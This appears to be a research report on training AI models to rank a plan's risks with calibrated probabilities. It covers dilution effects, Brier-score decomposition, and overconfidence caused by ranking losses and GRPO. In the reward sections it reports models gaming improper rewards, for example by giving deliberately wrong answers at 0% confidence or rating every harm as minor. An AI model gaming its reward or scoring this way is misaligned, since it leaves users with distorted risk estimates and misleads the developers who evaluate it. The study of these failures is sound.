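The argument from unknown values holds, but for fewer comparisons than it seems to. The licence overrun would outrank the backups only if a dollar lost to licences mattered more than 22 times as much to the clinic as a dollar lost to missing records. Hardly any manager feels that way, so the model can put the backups higher without knowing this manager's values. It does need to know them to rank the backups against the dosage bug, because the dosage bug moves ahead if the clinic considers an injured patient more than a third worse than the table's $1.5 million implies.

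### How minor risks dilute serious ones

The calculation about the 50 cents assumed that the only drawback of an extra item is the time it takes to read. Sivanathan and Kakkar found another drawback. Psychologists had known for decades that irrelevant information makes people's judgments less extreme, an effect they call *dilution*. Sivanathan and Kakkar tested whether relevant but weak information has the same effect when people judge a list of dangers. In six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States, participants saw or heard about either all of a drug's side effects or only the serious ones, and rated their overall severity from 1 to 7. The table shows five of the experiments, and the sixth is in the paper's supplement.

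| Material | People compared | Rating, all side effects | Rating, serious ones only | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio advertisement for Cymbalta (depression) | 804 | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Print advertisement for Lunesta (sleep) | 400 | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| One-page fact box for Abilify (depression) | 399 | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Advertisement text for Concerta (attention disorder) | 452 | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
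| Short text about an invented sleep drug | 400 | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

In every case, people who learned about more side effects considered them less severe. Pooling the six experiments gives a small effect, with a *d* of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366), where *d* is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A randomly chosen person who saw the short list would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the full list about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the extra items made no difference.

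The change that produced it was small too. The Cymbalta experiment cut three seconds from a 78-second advertisement, removing only the mentions of nausea, dry mouth and constipation. People who heard the full version remembered slightly more of the serious side effects (3.18 compared with 2.78), so inattention doesn't explain the result.

Sivanathan and Kakkar's explanation is that people average the items when they should add them. In the clinic's table, the two largest risks have an average expected loss of $35,000. Adding the other four raises the total from $70,000 to $78,400 but lowers the average to about $13,100. A reader who used only the average would think the move much safer after hearing about four more risks. Real readers evidently react less strongly, since the ratings dropped by less than half a point.

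Most of the experiments also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and those ratings were lower with the full list too. For Abilify, the average rating was 5.23 with the full list and 5.60 with the serious effects alone. The Concerta group also rated the drug as safer after reading the full list. People could read "How serious are the drug's side effects?" as a question about the average side effect, which would make a lower rating for the full list correct, but the question about overall risk is harder to read that way.

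The last experiment in the table matters most for how to design an answer, because emphasis removed the dilution without removing any information. A third group of 204 people read the full list with the serious side effects in large bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Their average rating was 5.84, compared with 5.85 from people who saw only the serious effects and 5.52 from people who saw the plain full list.

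Changing the order had no such clear effect. In a separate test with about 200 people, the average rating was 5.62 when the minor side effects came first and 5.72 when they came last, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it suggests that putting risks in the right order may not protect the reader from dilution if the answer gives no sign that the order means anything.

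The evidence that longer lists change decisions is weaker than the evidence that they change ratings. In the experiments that report this comparison, the longer lists did not directly make the drugs significantly more attractive. The claim that they help to sell drugs depends on a statistical link between lower ratings of severity and higher ratings of attractiveness. All the participants in the five main experiments came from one online marketplace, and nobody was choosing a drug they would actually take. The experiments repeat one another with different drugs and formats, but a limited search found no independent replication. The results also may not apply to a chatbot's advice, because the manager isn't being sold anything and can ask a follow-up question.

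Even with these limits, the results weaken the case for including small risks just to be safe. If the clinic's manager reads six equally weighted problems and concludes that the move looks fairly routine, the four minor ones have taken two minutes to read and made the move seem less risky than it is.

### Ranking by the user's priorities

A model that doesn't know the user's priorities can still rank risks if it states what the ranking depends on. For the clinic, it might write: "Test the backups and check the dosage fields before you switch over. If harm to patients outweighs everything else, start with the dosage fields. Otherwise start with the backups. The other four problems are worth knowing about but shouldn't delay the move." The manager still makes the value judgment, as OpenAI's Spec intends, but learns which two problems matter most. The model can then give the other four a line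 each to meet the demand for completeness.

Working out when the order would change helps to decide which conditions to mention. In the clinic's table, the dosage bug overtakes the backups if a dosage error costs more than $2 million rather than the assumed $1.5 million, because 2% of $2 million is $40,000. A manager could easily believe either figure, so the condition is worth mentioning. Vendor delay would have to cost $75,000 rather than $8,000 to overtake the dosage bug, so it needs no condition unless the clinic has an unusual deadline. A model will rarely have figures this exact, but it can estimate roughly how wrong an assumption would have to be to change its advice.

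A model could instead ask the user first. This makes sense when the stakes are high and the top priority depends on the answer, and capable models can use a cost ratio if the user states one. For a quick question, asking is a nuisance, and a conditional ranking lets the manager start without another round of messages.

Models don't seem to state their assumptions often unless prompted. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject from a question, the models asked for clarification 33.7% of the time. When they answered anyway, only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed. A missing subject is more obvious than a missing priority, so the figure could be even lower for advice about plans. However, the models were told to be concise, which may have lowered the 5.7% figure.

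A model can also use conditions to avoid making a judgment. Four priorities that might each be high or low make 16 combinations, and an answer that covered them all would replace an even list of risks with an even list of scenarios. A condition should appear near the top only if it would change what the user does first. When the backups matter more than the screen layout under any priorities a clinic is likely to have, the model should say so without conditions.

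## Can a model be trained to rank without becoming overconfident?

A model can probably be trained to rank without becoming overconfident if developers score its probabilities against what happens instead of rewarding only the right order. In several experiments, such training improved both ranking and calibration. It can also fail badly, because one common training algorithm turns a sound score into a reward for *overconfidence* (stating more certainty, or sharper distinctions, than the evidence supports). A limited search found no experiment that trains a model to rank the concerns about a plan by expected loss.

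### Scoring a stated probability

The usual score is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that gives the clinic's backup problem a 10% chance scores 0.81 if the problem occurs and 0.01 if it doesn't.

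The table gives the expected total score for the backups (true probability 10%) and the dosage bug (true probability 2%). The total equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% (true) | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.1128 | 0.1096 |
| 6% and 6% (even) | 0 | 0 | 0.1128 | 0.1128 |
| 2% and 10% (reversed) | 0.0128 | 0.0032 | 0.1128 | 0.1224 |
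| 90% and 50% (right order, far too high) | 0.8704 | 0.0032 | 0.1128 | 0.9800 |

Ranking and calibration are separate targets. The last row ranks the two risks perfectly, but its loss is about nine times that of the true probabilities. The even answer, which doesn't rank the risks at all, is calibrated on average and has a loss only 3% higher than that of the true probabilities.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this way of splitting the score in 1973. It groups forecasts with the same probability. *Reliability* is the average squared gap between each group's forecast probability and how often its events happened, so zero is best, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and it measures how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently. *Uncertainty* depends only on how common the events are, so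 the model can't change it.

In these terms, the goal is to raise resolution while keeping reliability near zero. High resolution alone isn't enough, because the reversed forecasts in the table have the same resolution as the true ones. But if reliability is zero, events given higher probabilities happen more often, so any events the model gives different probabilities are ranked in the right order.

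The penalty for an even answer isn't always this small. If a model gave all six of the clinic's risks their average probability of 37%, its expected loss would be 46% higher than with the true probabilities. But the largest share of that increase (42%) would come from complaints about the screen layout, the least important risk, because their true probability of 80% is furthest from the average. A plain Brier score would therefore reward the model most for getting that risk right.

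### Honest probabilities and severity weights

Let *p* be the true probability of an event and *q* the stated one. The expected Brier loss is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the squared term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore does best by reporting its actual estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Another is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It distinguishes more sharply between unlikely events. For the backups and the dosage bug, the even answer loses 7% more than the truth under the logarithmic score and 3% more under the Brier score.

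Developers can fix the problem with the screen layout by multiplying each risk's Brier loss by its severity. If the weight is *s*, the expected loss becomes *s*(*q* − *p*)² + *sp*(1 − *p*), which is still lowest at *q* = *p*. If the weights are the costs in the clinic's table, the layout's share of the penalty for the even answer drops below 0.1%, and the dosage bug's share rises to 86%.

Weighting errors by severity works only if someone fixes the weights before the outcome is known. If a developer instead counts harms that occur ten times as heavily as harms that don't, a model that estimates a probability *p* minimizes its expected loss by reporting 10*p* / (10*p* + 1 − *p*). A model that estimates a 2% chance of the dosage bug would then do best by reporting 17%. A model that chose its own weights could reduce its loss by rating every harm as minor. The weights determine how much the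 accuracy of each probability counts in training, but they don't teach the model how severe a harm is.

### How forced rankings create overconfidence

The most common losses for training a model to rank directly depend only on the difference between two scores. Like reward models, they use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert that difference into the chance that one concern is worse than another. Adding the same amount to every score therefore doesn't change the loss. If the scores are log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), probabilities of 10% and 2% have scores of −2.20 and −3.89. Adding 4.39 to both scores raises the probabilities to 90% and 62% but leaves the loss the same.

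Ranking losses also exaggerate differences when the training data leave out disagreement among experts. Suppose 60% of experts consider the backups worse than the dosage bug and 40% say the opposite. A developer could record only the majority's choice or keep the split as a *soft label*, which is a probability instead of a yes or no.

| Gap between the scores | Implied chance that the backups are worse | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the 60–40 label |
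|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.007 |

With the majority label, a bigger gap between the scores always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing them apart until something else stops it. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the implied chance is 60%, at a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Recording all the experts' votes as separate examples has the same effect as the soft label. Since experts agree only weakly on severity, training on the majority label would often make a model more certain than the experts are.

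A soft label of 50–50 trains a model to give two risks equal scores. Developers who discard ties or force labelers to choose remove the examples that would teach the model to describe two risks as about equal. But a 50–50 label can also mean that half the experts think one risk is far worse and the other half think the opposite. In that case, the model should explain what the order depends on instead of calling it a tie.

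Soft labels also record how many experts agree on the order, not how large they think the difference is. If every expert thought the backups were slightly worse than the dosage bug, the label would be 100% and the gap would again grow without limit. Asking the experts how likely each problem is and how much harm it would do avoids this.

Search engines offer the closest precedent for training a model on both the order of items and their probabilities. They need to rank results well and also estimate realistically how often people will click. Bai and Yan (2022), in *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance*, point out that the two goals can conflict when a ranking loss is added to a probability loss. For example, softmax, a common ranking loss, is lowest when two scores differ by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For probabilities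 of 80% and 40%, that difference is 0.69, but calibrated log-odds need a difference of 1.79, so no single set of scores can satisfy both.

Bai and Yan designed a ranking loss that is compatible with the probability loss and tested it on YouTube Search, where it improved both the ranking and the click predictions. But a search engine produces a vast number of clicks to train on, while a clinic moves its records perhaps once a decade, so there is far less data on what goes wrong in such a move.

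*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies comparison to language models by having a model write several answers to one question and training it to state more confidence in the better ones. The paper argues that such comparisons are more trustworthy than pushing each confidence toward 0 or 1, because one outcome isn't a probability. That is true of a single answer, but a proper scoring rule only has to be right on average over many answers. Comparisons alone also couldn't distinguish confidences of 10% and 2% from confidences of 90% and 62%.

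### Training models to state their confidence

Most experiments on calibration train a model's confidence in its own answers, because researchers can check those immediately. An early paper, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), found that ordinary preference training contributed to overconfidence because reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. The paper proposed either adding confidence scores to the reward model's training or adjusting each reward by comparing it with the average of past rewards. Both methods reduced calibration error in the paper's own tests.

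In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a proper scoring rule to the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss of the confidence. The training set had 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of them, the researchers had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so uncertainty was often warranted.

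The table compares this reward with a reward for correctness alone. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. The "other tasks" are six sets of questions unlike the training data.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
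|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained on correctness alone, its stated confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Adding the Brier score to the training improved both ranking and calibration, and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyze its uncertainty first helped much less, reducing its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

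The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks, where the calibration error was still large, at 0.21. On some of these tasks, the model gave answers that couldn't all be true confidence levels that added up to more than 100%. In mathematics, a separate model trained to predict whether each answer was correct ranked the answers better (an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67) and had the same calibration error. A developer might therefore do as well by adding a second model as by retraining the first.

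*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic score to train only a model's confidence, not its answers. On trivia questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The two remedies from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* did little in the same test, with calibration errors of 0.33 and 0.36.

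Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested questions with several correct answers, which are closer to a list of risks. The model listed its answers and rated its confidence in each. Calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69, so training corrected the model's general level of confidence more than it improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On a test of common sense, calibration error didn't improve, while AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

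*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward of Damani and colleagues to lists. The model gives a fixed number of distinct answers, each with its own confidence, and is rewarded both for including correct answers and for calibrating the confidence of each one. When only one answer can be right, the confidences cannot total more than 100%. The clinic's risks would need the version for several right answers, which has no such limit, because more than one risk can occur.

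In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later tried to improve calibration on unfamiliar tasks by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A correct answer earns less reward if the two confidences differ, and a wrong answer earns less if confidence in the reasoning was high. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B's calibration error was 0.17, compared with 0.22 under the method of Damani and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.66. With the older Qwen2.5-7B, calibration error fell from 0.20 to 0.16, but AUROC stayed at 0.54.

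Some of this gain may come from a general push toward lower confidence. With the extra terms, the reward is no longer strictly proper. If both terms have a weight of 1, for instance, the formula implies that a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 40%. Lower confidence helps if the model was overconfident, but it doesn't by itself improve the ranking.

### Choosing what to be scored on

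A model that chooses its own answers can choose ones that make it easy to score well. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. The reward used by Damani and colleagues prevents this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability, it earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward.

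However, if the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily, a deliberately wrong answer can score better than an honest one. When the penalty counts double, an honest answer with a 25% chance of being right scores −0.125 on average, while the deliberately wrong one scores 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem and shows that models do exploit the others on real question sets.

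Even a sound reward can do too little to encourage guessing. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast news events with a reward equivalent to that of Damani and colleagues. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average under this reward, so the model gained little by guessing. Adding an extra point for a correct answer raised the average reward for such a guess to 0.11 and cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

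The same problem would be worse for risks. A model that chose its own concerns and was scored only with a plain Brier score could warn the clinic that a meteorite might hit the building, state a probability of 0%, and receive no penalty. Developers would have to fix the list of concerns in advance or separately reward the model for including the ones that account for most of the expected loss.

Tan and colleagues also describe proper rewards that penalize overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse. Reporting the true probability still earns the highest expected reward, but the remaining errors tend to be in one direction. Underestimating is cautious when a model states its confidence in an answer, but dangerous when it estimates the probability of a disaster.

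### When the training algorithm distorts the score

A proper score doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts if the training algorithm changes the score before updating the model. GRPO, which many of the rubric experiments use, changes it by dividing the rewards for each group of answers by their standard deviation.

Suppose a risk has a true probability of 10% and the model writes two forecasts, one of 10% and one of 1%. Under the Brier score, the 10% forecast has a lower expected loss (0.090 compared with 0.098). The 1% forecast scores slightly better in the nine cases out of ten when nothing happens, but much worse in the tenth. With only two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between their scores into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. Training then favors the 1% forecast, because it scores better nine times out of ten. Like the majority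 label, this method counts how often one side does better but ignores by how much.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect with a logarithmic reward and 20 categories of artificial questions, each with its own true probability. Ordinary GRPO pushed forecasts to 1%, the lowest allowed, for every category with a true probability below 50%, and to 99%, the highest allowed, for every category above 50%. Leaving out the division fixed this and reduced calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy was about the same.

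On a list of risks, this training would make a model overconfident and also make it rate the risks evenly. The clinic's backups, dosage bug, vendor delay and licence overrun all have probabilities below 50%, so a model trained this way could give all four 1%. In the artificial experiment, ranking was also worse with the division, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.82 without it.

Forecasts of real events also drift to extremes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 7.9% were, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or became nonsense, so the researchers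 added penalties for unreadable text.

### Training on real outcomes

Forecasting is closer to risk assessment than trivia is, because nobody knows the answer when the model responds. It also provides a noisier training signal. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that rewards based on outcomes are rare and arrive late, and that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to explain why that outcome had to happen.

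With enough events, the noise averages out. Turtel and colleagues tested their Polymarket models on 1,265 later questions. Their best combination of forecasts had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training, 0.202 for OpenAI's larger o1 and 0.151 for the market's own prices. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, and it also became better calibrated on general tests of knowledge and reasoning unrelated to forecasting. Both projects used models that are now old, so the comparisons with commercial models matter less than the gains from training.

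Researchers usually avoid waiting a long time for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened but are too recent for the model to know. *FutureWorld* (2026) instead trains a model on questions that are still unresolved, updating it once the answers arrive, and reports that its forecasts improve as training continues.

The best evidence on uncommon harms comes from *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026). The researchers used the logarithmic score to train GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict whether supplies of a product, or supplies to a country, would suffer an unusually large disruption the next month. The model saw recent news and the current level of disruption. Such a disruption occurred in about 15% of the 4,972 training questions and 10% of the 452 test questions.

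| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Shocks among its top 10% of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 0.053 | 35% |
| Always the past average | 0.095 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | 0.130 | 9% |
| Same model before training | 0.143 | 0.174 | 13% |

The last column measures ranking among the cases a manager would act on. The trained model's top tenth contained about 16 shocks, compared with 4 for GPT-5, which did no better than random picking. The model improved at both ranking and calibration. Still, 16 shocks is a small number, the test covered only four months, and the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells this kind of training. The task also compares one type of event across many products and countries, whereas a clinic has to compare different types of event within one plan.

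*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, comes closer to training on concerns themselves. American public companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they rarely say how likely each one is. The researchers used a Gemini model to turn these descriptions into 6,109 questions with deadlines, such as whether the betting company DraftKings would stop operating in any state because of a new ban. They then used Gemini to check later filings for the answers. About a third of the events happened.

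Training Qwen3-32B on 5,609 of these questions with the Brier score reduced its calibration error on the other 500 from 0.142 to 0.029 and improved its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.198. GPT-5, with no special training, had a Brier score of 0.199 despite a calibration error of 0.081. By Murphy's decomposition, a forecaster with worse calibration but nearly the same Brier score probably has higher resolution, so GPT-5 may have separated the risks at least as well as the trained model. The trained model's clearest advantage was that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The paper doesn't report a measure of ranking that would show which model separated the risks better.

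Its outcomes also leave out severity. A risk counts as having happened if the company later reports it, whether the damage was trivial or ruinous. Some questions aren't about harms at all, such as whether the chip designer Ceva would announce a share buyback. And a company may describe a setback vaguely or leave it out, which would teach the model to underestimate the risk.

### Training the ranking of concerns

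Several systems train models in some of the skills needed to list concerns well. In medicine, *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards a model for placing the correct answer near the top of a ranked list. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a higher reward for a shorter list of possible diagnoses. If the reward is 1 divided by the position of the correct answer, a model maximizes its expected reward by sorting answers from most to least probable. This puts an unlikely but deadly diagnosis at the bottom, and the reward doesn't require the model to estimate how likely each diagnosis is in its answer.

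*ReviewRL* (2025) trains a model to review scientific papers, rewarding it for matching human ratings and for the quality of its review as judged by another model. *CIVER* (2026) trains a code reviewer to keep findings that are valid and don't repeat one another. Neither reward measures how well the order of the concerns matches the harm they went on to cause. Rubrics, whether grouped or not, don't measure this either.

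To run an experiment on concerns, researchers would have to fix the list of concerns for each plan before anyone knew the outcome, with a deadline and a rough estimate of the damage for each concern. Afterwards they would need to know which ones happened, how much damage they did and what people had done to prevent them. Accident reports alone wouldn't be enough because they leave out the plans in which the same risk came to nothing, so a model trained on them would overestimate how common disasters are.

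Prevention causes the opposite error. If the clinic reads the warning and tests its backups, the problem never occurs, and the warning looks like a false alarm. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to play down the risks people take most seriously. Researchers could reduce this error by using past plans written by people who never saw the model's forecasts, provided the outcomes came too late to be in its training data. They would still have to record precautions people took for other reasons.

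When events are rare, researchers also need many plans. To test whether the true probabilities for the backups and the dosage bug score better than an estimate of 6% for both, they would need about 540 clinics for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and only about 11 of those clinics would have a dosage error. The test needs so many because the expected difference in Brier loss is only 0.0032 per clinic, while chance moves that difference by about 0.026. Pooling many kinds of plan, as the SEC study pooled nearly 2,000 companies, is more realistic than studying clinics alone. But the model would then have to learn lessons from hospital software that also apply to a restaurant lease.

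To fill some of the gaps in real outcomes, researchers could plant flaws of known severity in plans or use experts' probabilities as soft labels, though a model trained on those probabilities would also learn the experts' mistakes. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) checks models' risk estimates on related questions with known answers. It asks models to predict how often an AI agent will succeed at tests of hacking skill, given other agents' results, and reports calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Such checks show whether a model can estimate frequencies from similar cases, which may not exist for a plan's worst risk.

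If a model learned to estimate each risk's probability and severity well, it might not need training in ranking. A few lines of code could multiply the two estimates, sort the results and mark those too close to rank. The model would still have to write an answer that made the order clear, and Chandak and colleagues left long written forecasts out of their work because it is unclear how to grade them.

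*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) suggests grading a model's writing by its effect on readers' forecasts. It trained a model to write passages that help readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions, using simulated readers because human ones cost too much. The passages also improved the calibration of real people's forecasts, and the benefit carried over to scientific questions.

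For the clinic, a reader who sees only the model's answer could estimate each problem's probability and harm. A severity-weighted Brier score would compare the probabilities with what happened, and a separate score would do the same for the harm estimates. An even list would lead the reader to give every risk similar estimates, which lowers resolution, while an alarming list would raise all the estimates, which worsens reliability. Unlike most rubrics, a reward based on these scores would depend on the answer's order and emphasis as well as its content. No study found for this report has tried such a reward on risks.
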